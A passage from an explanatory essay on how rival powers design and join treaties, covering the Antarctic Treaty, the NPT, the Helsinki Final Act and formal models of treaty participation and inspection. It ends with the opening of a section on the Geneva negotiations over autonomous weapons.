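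The claimants gave up more in practice than Article IV suggests. A government that owns territory can normally decide who enters it and whose law applies. In Antarctica, foreign scientists may work on claimed land, foreign observers may inspect it, and under Article VIII the observers, exchanged scientists and their staffs answer only to the courts of their own countries. Australia kept its claim but could not use it to evict the Soviet stations. It had probably never intended to try, so here too the treaty mostly confirmed existing practice.

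The best evidence that the treaty had an effect comes from the Antarctic Peninsula. In 1955 Britain had tried to take Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice, but both refused to accept its jurisdiction, and all three had been building stations partly to support their claims. After the treaty took effect in 1961, they stopped threatening one another there. Even when Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, outside the treaty area, both remained parties and kept the war out of Antarctica. The treaty did not end their territorial ambitions. In 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its bases to give birth there, although under Article IV the birth could not strengthen its claim.

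The parties also came to rely on the clause, including the Soviet Union, which had once demanded a part in any settlement. In 1978 they were negotiating a convention on Antarctic marine life. *Proposal Submitted by the Delegation of the United Soviet Socialist Republics* (1978), from the Antarctic Treaty Special Consultative Meeting, contains a Soviet draft with much the same no-renunciation wording, which helped keep the question unsettled.

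### The date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

A clause like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, which set aside the question of who owned territory, could not have dealt with nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or does not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) instead places states in two classes with different duties. Article IX of the text, reproduced in the UN disarmament office's (UNODA) *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967.

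Five countries met the definition: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France (which first tested in 1960) and China (which first tested in October 1964). The treaty does not name them, which was convenient in China's case because in 1968 the United States did not recognise the government in Beijing and Taiwan still held China's seat at the United Nations. Taiwan signed and ratified the treaty as China. Beijing could still join as a nuclear-weapon state without anyone's approval, because Article IX also allows any state to accede at any time.

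India would have had to join on quite different terms.

| Subject | China or France | India |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weapons | No date for giving them up | May not make or acquire any (Article II) |
| Transfers | May not pass weapons to anyone, or help a state in the other class to make them (Article I) | May not receive weapons or seek help in making them (Article II) |
| Inspection at home | None required | International safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
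| Disarmament | Must pursue negotiations in good faith (Article VI) | The same |
| Amendments | Each can block one by voting against it (Article VIII) | Can block one only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |

The superpowers had drafted the treaty together. Moscow's main concern was West Germany. In *The Warsaw Pact's Campaign for "European Security"* (1970), the RAND analyst Johnson explains that the Soviet bloc had revived its call for a European security conference at the end of 1964 to prevent NATO from forming a nuclear force that included West Germans. The United States gave up on that force over the next few years, but it would not stop keeping nuclear weapons in allied countries and training allied crews to deliver them in wartime.

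Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ban the transfer of nuclear weapons "or control over" them and do not mention alliances. The American government told its allies that the treaty did not affect existing arrangements, because the weapons stayed under American control unless war came. It showed this interpretation to Moscow, which did not contest it at the time. On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament committee submitted identical drafts. In its *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, now published by the National Security Archive, Washington asked other governments to support the text. The Soviet Union had obtained its main goal of a Germany without its own bomb, and the United States had kept its alliance intact, which was what it most wanted.

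### Why China and France waited until 1992

China could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its arsenal when the treaty opened in 1968, but its newspapers denounced the treaty that year as a fraud meant to preserve the two superpowers' nuclear monopoly. The charge had some basis, because the treaty forbade most countries to build nuclear weapons, as China had just done, and set no deadline for American or Soviet disarmament. China's government rejected the treaty despite its own exemption because it opposed both superpowers and presented itself as a defender of the countries they dominated.

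France also stayed out, to protect its independence in nuclear matters, but its representative told the General Assembly in 1968 that France would behave exactly as if it were a party.

The definition did not change between 1968 and 1992, so it cannot explain why China changed its mind, but China's circumstances had changed a great deal. China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, when it wanted foreign reactors and technology for its new economic policy. Foreign suppliers and the American Congress cared about China's record on nuclear exports. China also had reason to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989.

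In June 1991 France announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states outside it. That August, during a visit by the Japanese prime minister, Chinese prime minister Li Peng announced that his government had decided in principle to join. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved, so the two-superpower monopoly that China had condemned no longer existed. When it acceded, China also declared Taiwan's signature and ratification void.

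None of these reasons is clearly decisive, but together they suggest that the treaty became more attractive to China as the disadvantages of staying out grew. The definition still mattered because it had removed the main obstacle long before China wanted to join. It is hard to imagine China joining in 1992 if it had first had to dismantle its weapons.

### Why India stayed out

India had called for a non-proliferation treaty. After China's first nuclear test, it joined other non-aligned states in a 1965 General Assembly resolution that demanded an acceptable balance between the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. In India's view, the 1968 treaty did not meet this standard, because it required non-nuclear states to renounce nuclear weapons permanently but required nuclear states only to negotiate on disarmament. India abstained when the General Assembly voted on it.

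Security mattered at least as much as principle. India had lost a war to China in 1962, and China had since acquired the bomb. Indian envoys asked the nuclear powers for guarantees against a Chinese nuclear attack but got none they considered reliable. By joining the treaty, India would have promised never to match China's arsenal, while the treaty accepted that arsenal indefinitely and the two countries still disputed their border.

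Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 would have required India to give up only the option of building nuclear weapons, since it had none. In May 1974 it tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The treaty makes no exception for such devices, and the test came more than seven years after the cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. After India tested weapons openly in 1998, it could have joined only by disarming. China's accession in 1992 did not reduce what India would have to give up, and may have made the terms harder to accept, because China now held a legal status that India could not obtain.

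The parties could in theory have moved the date. But Article VIII requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, to approve an amendment, so China could have blocked the change. There was also good reason to keep the date fixed, because letting countries that tested later join with their bombs would have rewarded states for testing before they signed. The rule that let China join with its bombs therefore had to deny the same terms to any country that tested later.

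Other governments gave India some of the benefits of membership anyway. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted it from their usual requirement that a buyer place its entire nuclear programme under inspection. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors and kept its weapons.

### What the NPT changed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the superpowers in their dealings with each other. Both governments had already mostly refused to share nuclear weapons, and the treaty made that policy permanent without stopping them from building more. Their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s, although they had promised in Article VI to negotiate an end to the arms race.

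China's record after 1992 is mixed. It continued testing until 1996, and by independent estimates it had about 600 warheads in 2025, more than twice as many as when it joined. It became more restrained about exports, though not immediately. American intelligence believed that China had helped Pakistan to develop a bomb in the early 1980s. In 1995, three years after China acceded, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for uranium centrifuges in a plant that was not under inspection. The following year China promised not to assist such plants, and in 1997 it issued export-control regulations and joined a group of suppliers that applies the treaty's rules on exports. The treaty gave Washington a Chinese legal commitment to cite, but American sanctions and the prospect of buying American reactors also contributed to the change.

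The treaty's most demanding duties fell on other states. More than 180 have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to open their nuclear industries to inspection. Many had never wanted a bomb, but some gave up a real capability. South Africa dismantled six nuclear devices before it joined in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia and joined as non-nuclear states. Such promises can fail, as they did when North Korea built a weapons programme while it was a party to the treaty and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

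The objection therefore holds for the nuclear powers but not for the treaty as a whole. The rivals could agree partly because they placed the heaviest obligations on other states. Article X made joining easier for every state by letting a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Settling Berlin before the conference

The Helsinki agreement began with an appeal that the Warsaw Pact issued in Budapest on 17 March 1969, two days after the Soviet counter-attack on Zhenbao. The Pact's members called for a conference on European security and did not mention American participation. On 3 April the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that Moscow would agree to American participation if an American ally proposed it.

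In a memorandum to Nixon that day, quoted in the Department of State's *European Security, 1969–1976*, Kissinger called this a major change in Soviet policy. The next day he wrote that the Soviets had taken the same position before when Western governments criticised their proposals. His second account fits the record better, since in 1954 Moscow had offered the United States full membership of its failed European treaty. The Warsaw Pact first publicly accepted American and Canadian participation in June 1970. Johnson thought the concession was tactical, because Soviet spokesmen still did not admit that the United States had any legitimate role in Europe's future security.

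Kissinger advised Nixon not to make an issue of attendance, so that Moscow would not think it was doing the Americans a favour. The Germans had more at stake, because the Budapest appeal called for recognition of East Germany and of existing frontiers, including the Oder-Neisse line. In 1945 the victors had placed the German lands east of this line under Polish administration pending a peace settlement that never came. Poland considered the border permanent, while West Germany and the United States held that only a peace treaty could settle it. Dobrynin insisted that the demands were not preconditions, but a conference that opened with them would probably have ended like the one at Geneva in 1955. In July 1969 Kissinger warned the West German ambassador that his country would often be "a minority of one".

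NATO made its attendance conditional on progress over Berlin. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, which could obstruct the roads and railways to it, and the Soviet Union had provoked two crises over the city in twenty years. A July 1975 briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975) dates the condition to December 1969, when NATO began saying in successive documents that a four-power agreement on Berlin could lead the allies to take part.

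Willy Brandt's new government in Bonn was meanwhile negotiating directly with the East. East Germany's leader, Walter Ulbricht, apparently objected strongly, but the Warsaw Pact's leaders overruled him and agreed to such contacts at a meeting in Moscow that December. In August 1970 West Germany and the Soviet Union signed a treaty renouncing force and describing all of Europe's frontiers as inviolable, including the Oder-Neisse line and the border between the two German states. Bonn also handed over a letter stating that the treaty did not conflict with its aim of achieving German unity by free self-determination, and Moscow accepted the letter without protest. West Germany had promised not to attack its border with East Germany, but it had not agreed that the border should be permanent.

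The four powers used a similar method in the agreement on Berlin that they signed on 3 September 1971. They could not agree on whether it concerned the whole city or only its western sectors, so they wrote of "the relevant area". They declared that the agreement did not affect their legal positions, which let each government keep its own view of Berlin's status. They also agreed that nobody would change the existing situation unilaterally. The Soviet Union promised that civilian traffic to West Berlin would be unimpeded. The Western powers confirmed that their sectors were not a constituent part of West Germany, though ties between the two could develop.

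The governments solved the problem of who would go first by making the steps depend on one another. Bonn would not ratify its treaty with Moscow without a satisfactory Berlin agreement, and Moscow would not bring the Berlin agreement into force until Bonn ratified. Both took effect on 3 June 1972. Preparatory talks for the European conference opened in Helsinki that November, and in December the two German states signed a treaty on their relations "without prejudice" to their different views on the national question. They exchanged permanent missions, which Bonn did not call embassies. East Germany obtained most of the international recognition it had sought without West Germany having to describe it as a foreign country.

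### Two sentences about frontiers

By the time the conference began its main negotiations in 1973, West Germany had already accepted the most painful frontiers in separate treaties, so repeating the principle would be a much smaller concession. But a new text that made frontiers impossible to change could still end its hope of reunification, and Moscow wanted an unqualified principle of inviolability.

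The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) contains both positions. In Principle III, the participants regard one another's frontiers as inviolable and promise to refrain from "assaulting" them. In Principle I, on sovereign equality, they accept that international law allows frontiers to change "by peaceful means and by agreement". West Germany had insisted on the provision for peaceful change with NATO's support, and American diplomats actively helped negotiate it.

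Because the statements were in separate principles, the Soviet Union could present Principle III as the confirmation of Europe's post-war borders that it had sought, while West Germany could point to Principle I. The two principles are compatible, since Principle III forbids seizing territory and Principle I allows borders to change by consent. The participants also agreed to interpret each principle in light of the others. West Germany already had its bilateral treaty and its letter on unity when it came to Helsinki, whereas China had no border settlement with Moscow.

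Principle I also gives every state the right to belong or not to belong to treaties of alliance. Molotov's 1954 draft would have barred the parties from alliances that contradicted its purposes, so Moscow had changed its position considerably. At the end of the principles, the participants noted that the declaration did not affect their existing rights, obligations and treaties. This protected NATO, the Warsaw Pact and the four powers' rights in Germany.

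The governments also chose not to make the text legally binding. In its closing lines, the signatories declare their determination to act on it and note the "high political significance" they attach to the results of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe. They asked Finland to send the text to the United Nations but not to register it as a treaty. According to the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library paper, the participants regarded it as a declaration of intent, and Western governments made clear that it did not formally recognise existing frontiers.

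A binding treaty would have looked more like the peace settlement that the West had refused to sign while Germany was divided. The United States did not recognise the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and it could sign a political declaration without changing that policy. The declaration also did not need the American Senate's approval. But because it was not binding, no party could take another to court for ignoring it.

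### What happened after Helsinki

Many Western critics complained in 1975 that the Final Act gave away too much, because it seemed to accept Soviet control of Eastern Europe in return for promises that Moscow would ignore. The evidence from the first few years supported them. Under the Act's modest military measures, governments would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks in advance, but on Soviet territory this applied only within 250 kilometres of the western frontier. The Soviet authorities also kept imprisoning dissidents.

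The human rights provisions had an effect that Soviet leaders had not planned. In 1976 a few dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to monitor their government's compliance, work that the New World Encyclopedia's *Helsinki Accords* traces to these provisions. The authorities arrested most of the group's members, and by 1982 it had stopped working. But similar groups formed elsewhere in Eastern Europe, and Western governments raised individual cases at the follow-up meetings that the Final Act provided for. Soviet behaviour at home had changed little, but the government now had to answer to other governments for commitments it had signed.

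The military provisions became stricter over time. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm that grew out of the Helsinki process, the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military activities on its territory west of the Urals that it could not refuse. American inspectors visited an exercise near Minsk the following year. Gorbachev's new policies were probably the main cause, but he was also able to make the concession by extending existing rules in an existing forum, without having to propose a new security system for Europe.

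The clauses on peaceful change and alliances mattered most in 1990. The frontier between the two German states disappeared by agreement, as Principle I had allowed. In Washington on 31 May, President George H. W. Bush reminded Gorbachev that under the Helsinki principles every state could choose its alliances, and asked whether this applied to a united Germany. Gorbachev said that it did. Some of his advisers were visibly dismayed, since keeping a united Germany out of NATO had been a Soviet aim since the 1950s. The East German state was already collapsing and Moscow badly needed Western credit, so the Final Act did not cause this outcome. But Gorbachev could accept it as the application of a principle his country had endorsed fifteen years earlier, when the endorsement had seemed to require almost no concession from the Soviet Union.

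## 1994 to 2020: models and data on who joins treaties and at what price

Countries with territorial claims in Antarctica kept them under the Antarctic Treaty, and China kept its nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From the 1990s onwards, economists and political scientists built formal models of when governments join treaties, mostly ones about pollution or trade rather than weapons. The models separate reasons for refusing that are hard to tell apart in the case histories, but they can't be used to work out what Stalin or Mao would have signed.

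### The joining condition

A government has reason to join a treaty when

G − P − R > O

Here G is what the government gains from the other parties' restraint, and P is the price of joining. R, the risk of being cheated, is the chance that another party breaks its promise multiplied by the harm this would do. O is the gain or loss the government expects if it stays out. It is positive if outsiders still benefit from the members' restraint, and negative if the members penalise them.

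Suppose for simplicity that R and O are both zero and that a drafter can offer its rival three versions of a treaty. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Drafter's net gain | Rival's gain | Rival's price | Rival's net gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | 12 | 10 | 14 | −4 | The rival refuses |
| Rival's core claim reserved | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | Both join |
| Everything reserved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes |

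The rival will not sign the full treaty, so the drafter is choosing between 5 and nothing, even if reserving the claim feels like a loss of 7. With these numbers, compensating the rival for signing the full version would be a mistake. The two sides together gain 8 from the full treaty and 9 from the reserved one, so no payment could leave both better off than they are with the claim reserved.

The outlook is worse when the treaty regulates the claim itself. Suppose the drafter's whole gain of 12 comes from the rival giving up a weapon. If the treaty lets the rival keep it, the rival may be happy to join, but the drafter gains nothing. The Antarctic Treaty avoided this problem because it regulated what people did on the continent, not who owned it.

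When the claim cannot be set aside, the drafter has to compensate the rival or wait until the rival would accept less. A payment of 6 would leave the drafter with a net gain of 6 and the rival with a net gain of 2. But if the rival valued its weapon at 25 instead of 14, the full treaty would leave the two sides with a combined loss of 3, so no payment could make it worthwhile for both.

The risk of being cheated can also lead a rival to reject a well-drafted treaty. If the rival saw a one in four chance of being cheated, with a loss of 20, R would be 5 and it would refuse even the version that reserves its claim.

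### What a state can expect outside

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied the right-hand side of the condition. Because no third party can enforce a treaty between states, countries can refuse to join or withdraw, and an agreement lasts only if its members prefer to stay. In Barrett's first model, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of outsiders all depend on one another. His second is a repeated game in which members punish cheating, but only with penalties they would not later want to renegotiate. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

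A simple example shows why. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to every country, including itself. If two countries cut, each would pay 5 and receive 4, so neither would cut. If three cut, each would receive 6, for a net gain of 1. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then stop cutting. A fourth country would stay out, since joining would cost it 5 and add only 2 to what it already receives. The treaty therefore has three members whether ten countries share the resource or a hundred. If there were ten and all of them cut, each would have a net gain of 15.

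Free-riding of this kind matters less between two great powers, because neither is likely to keep holding back while the other builds freely. It matters more when a treaty also binds many other states. From 1968 to 1992, for example, China was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but benefited from Japan's and West Germany's promises not to build nuclear weapons.

In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could penalize countries that stay out, but he doubted that strong ones would be credible or legitimate. He preferred to split the problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Splitting a security treaty in the same way might let a rival join the parts that do not touch its core claims. But states might then join only the parts that require little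 of them and stay out of the one that matters.

### Do more members make a treaty shallower?

A treaty that changes little can still look successful if many states join and obey it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with international regulations, usually with little enforcement. But they argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties, which require more change, create more temptation to cheat and so should need more enforcement. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements.

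If reluctant states join only shallow treaties, a drafter has to choose between breadth and depth. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, suggested reducing this trade-off by having a few committed states begin and then admit others in sequence according to their preferences.

In their model, the members of an agreement vote on one policy for all of them. For example, eleven states might be numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. If all eleven join and a simple majority decides, they will adopt the limit that state 6 prefers. If only the first five join, they will adopt the stricter limit that state 3 prefers.

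Suppose that the five founders adopt state 3's limit and require a two-thirds majority to change it, as Downs and colleagues assumed. They can admit states 6, 7 and 8 one at a time without losing the limit. Five of the eight members then want a laxer limit, but they need six votes, which they get only when state 9 joins. The treaty has therefore kept a strict limit with eight members, which it could not have done if all the states had written it together. As evidence, Downs and colleagues used the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements.

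This method is much less attractive to a rival, which would arrive last and have to accept a text written by its opponents' friends. It may also face harder terms than other latecomers. In Columbia SIPA's *Who Joins the Club?*, the political scientist Christina Davis summarises her research, which found that geopolitical alignment predicts membership of international organisations better than economic policy or the quality of government does. Rivals face more conditions and delays than allies do. If the treaty limits weapons, its founders must restrain themselves while the rival does not. Sequential admission therefore suits agreements that are worth having even if the rival never joins.

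Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that the trade-off depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. He also thought bargaining was a better model than voting, because a government that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign.

In Gilligan's model, one state proposes a separate limit for each member. The proposer must offer every other state enough both to make it sign and to keep it from cheating. In his five-state example, four states each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and the fifth, more reluctant state emits 2.

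| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Three of the other members accept tighter limits when the treaty includes the reluctant state, because they gain a great deal from its cut from 2 to 1.34. The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer worked in roughly this way. It allowed its members different levels of pollution, and when it took effect in 1989 they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals. Members of a shared currency, by contrast, have reason to keep unsuitable countries out because they must have a single money supply.

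Gilligan's result depends on the assumption that no treaty takes effect unless every invited state accepts it. In his example, the reluctant state would be better off staying out while the others made their cuts. It signs only because its refusal would stop those cuts. He acknowledged that this assumption is a limitation, since real treaties rarely need every relevant state's consent.

Separate limits are harder to accept in arms treaties than in pollution treaties, because a rival allowed more weapons than you can threaten you with them. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s gave Japan a smaller quota of battleships than Britain and the United States, and Japan eventually abandoned them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same drawback for India, because it set separate duties for two classes of states. Separate limits can therefore make a treaty easier for one state to join but harder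 for another.

Real treaties do not follow any one of these models closely. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, called the supposed dilemma too simple and probably misleading, because depth has several dimensions that appear in different features of a treaty's design. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argued that in trade agreements between groups of states, the trade-off appears in initial agreements but not in follow-up ones, because large groups have more varied preferences at the start, which discourages deep commitments.

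Governments can also combine one general treaty with separate bargains with individual states. Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a single agreement offered to every state ignores differences in the burden of complying. Bilateral agreements can be fitted to each state's burden, but each one has to be negotiated. West Germany made bilateral treaties of this kind with its eastern neighbours before the Helsinki conference.

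### Why a lasting treaty is harder to conclude

Two sides may disagree about which treaty to sign even when several would satisfy both. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that nearly all international problems involve both coordination and cheating, because governments first bargain over the terms of a treaty and then have to enforce it. He objected that earlier scholars had sorted these problems into one type or the other.

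An agreement is easier to enforce when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a government that cheats today loses many years of cooperation. Fearon pointed out that a long future also raises the stakes of the bargaining, so governments may delay agreement in the hope of better terms. Earlier theorists had concluded that a long future makes agreement more likely.

Suppose one version of a treaty gives the drafter a benefit of 6 a year and the rival 4, and another version reverses the figures. If the rival holds out for a year to get the second version, it loses the 4 it could have had. The second version would give it 2 more each year, so holding out makes no sense if the treaty will last one year, but the gain comes to 40 if it will last twenty. The drafter can make the same calculation, so both may hold out.

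Each side is also unsure of the least the other would accept, and each has reason to bluff. A government that refuses a treaty may be unable to meet its terms, or may want easier ones.

Fearon suggested that his theory explained the arms competition of the early Cold War better than existing accounts. This is plausible for the later disarmament talks, in which the two sides kept exchanging figures for the size of their armies. The theory fits the Baruch Plan less well, because bargaining delays an agreement only if some terms exist that both sides would prefer to no agreement, and most of the evidence on Stalin suggests that there were none in 1946.

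### Inspection that helps an enemy

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspection often makes a treaty harder to join, because it creates security risks that outweigh the reduced risk of being cheated. Inspectors who look for banned weapons may also learn where other weapons are, how well a base is defended or how to overthrow the government. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

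In their model, one state could secretly build a new weapon and another wants to stop it. Without inspections, the second state relies on its own spies and satellites. An agreement can then last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

S is the total benefit of the agreement to the two states, compared with having none. λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. W is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished. k is the cost of the programme, and δ slightly discounts later benefits. The left-hand side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right-hand side is its expected gain.

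This example sets S at 20, W at 50 and k at 1, and ignores δ. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state must be able to detect it at least 11% of the time. For a state that can arm more quickly, with a 20% chance of success in each period, the required rate rises to about 31%.

When spies and satellites are not good enough, a state can admit inspectors. But if inspections reveal too much, the other side may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that inspections become dangerous once they detect more than 20% of secret programmes. A treaty could still cover the slower programme, since any detection rate between 11% and 20% would satisfy both sides. No level of inspection would work for the faster one, which needs a rate above 20%.

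In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspections as thorough as they needed. Coe and Vaynman therefore reject the common explanation that arms control fails because rivals distrust each other. In their model, distrust prevents a treaty only when the inspections needed to overcome it are themselves dangerous.

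They test the argument on three periods. Between 1990 and 2003 the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, especially those of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. Washington was meanwhile trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether inspections threatened the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

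Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings support their account of Saddam's motives. Their conclusion about the war is more doubtful because it assumes that a government already trying to remove Saddam would have settled for disarming him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so ordinary spying was enough to check compliance. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly and factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed that its military stores were nearly empty. It wanted to hide this from its enemies and also from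 France, which might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. The United States feared that inspections would show Japan how weakly it defended the Philippines.

The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of missile numbers in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 could be used to count missile silos without the other side's permission. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to monitor. In talks from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed to inspect Soviet missile sites at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections at home either. Their proposal would therefore have worked as a joker in Nogee's sense, whether or not they meant it to.

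The talks resumed in 1985, and the two sides designed narrower inspections. American negotiators proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic waste and incompetence. When the two governments signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987, both knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but they judged that the inspections would catch enough.

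These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases therefore matter, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, so the figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused 40% of all failures to control arms. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, particularly on hawks who reject any agreement they consider unverifiable. Coe and Vaynman reply that governments could satisfy the hawks if thorough inspection were safe. This is persuasive about hawks who fear cheating, but less so about those who want military superiority and would oppose a treaty even if everyone obeyed it.

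According to the New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger and more hopeful role. She argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

The trade-off also helps explain why the Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica after refusing it for its atomic plants. Coe and Vaynman suggest that states can ease the problem with a neutral inspectorate that reports only violations, provided that both sides trust it and neither can plant spies in it. Better sensors also help, as does an open society, where outsiders can already learn much of what inspectors would see.

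Technology with both civilian and military uses remains difficult to limit by treaty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe governments' dilemma in wanting to restrain the military uses without losing valuable civilian ones. In the 1920s the powers could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, and spies could have verified the ban without inspectors, but every country would have lost its cars and tractors. Banning civilian AI systems to make limits on AI easier to check would create the same problem.

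### What a sample of treaties can show

Most evidence about treaty design comes from famous cases. To get a more representative picture, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos used a random sample, described in *The Continent of International Law*, that was drawn separately from agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. By 2016 it contained 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their treaties. Koremenos recorded each agreement's design and which of twelve recurring problems it had to solve, such as the temptation to cheat or a conflict over who gains most.

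About 70% of the agreements let a party withdraw. Only 19% contain an escape clause, which lets a state suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. More than half have a fixed duration, and governments often follow an expired agreement with a new one, so an agreement that has disappeared from the records may not have failed. Koremenos argues that a fixed term can make a promise more credible, because a state is more likely to keep a commitment that it can renegotiate when circumstances change.

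A fixed term also reduces the stakes that Fearon thought would make governments hold out for better terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its parties made it permanent only in 1995. A fixed term or a right to withdraw limits how long a rival is bound by the concessions it made to join. Either one helps less when a concession is hard to reverse, such as destroying weapons or showing inspectors where factories are.

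Koremenos also studies reservations, which she groups with vague wording, fixed durations and exit clauses as ways to handle uncertainty and conflicts over who gains most. Reservations matter mainly in treaties with many parties. A reservation to a treaty between two states is effectively a counter-offer, because the treaty cannot take effect until the other state accepts the change.

The sample has serious limits as evidence about great-power rivals. It contains only agreements that governments concluded, so it leaves out the Baruch Plan, Molotov's European treaty and Brezhnev's plan for Asia. It can show how often concluded treaties allow withdrawal, but not whether a withdrawal clause would have saved a proposal that failed. Of the world's tens of thousands of agreements, only a few dozen are important ones between great-power rivals, so a random sample of 234 probably includes very few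 of them.

Governments also choose clauses to suit the problems they expect. If treaties with exit clauses broke down more often, the clauses might be the cause, or negotiators might have put them in the treaties they trusted least. The Treaty Series also omits agreements that governments decide not to register, such as the Helsinki Final Act.

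## 2014 to 2026: negotiations on military AI

Nearly everything governments have agreed about military AI is a political commitment rather than a legal one, as the Helsinki Final Act was. They began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and on 21 November 2026 a conference there still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. It promised instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 that may or may not be binding.

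Most autonomous weapons do not depend on frontier AI, so a treaty on them would hardly slow the companies that train the largest models. But no other talks have pressed the United States, China and Russia for so long to say what legal limits on AI they would accept.

### Who takes part and how they decide

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving that particular strike (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

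The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols contain its restrictions on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and a state can join by accepting any two of them. The parties include all five permanent members of the Security Council, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The great powers therefore don't risk losing every vote, as the Soviet Union feared it would in 1946, but each can also prevent all the others from adopting a treaty in this forum.

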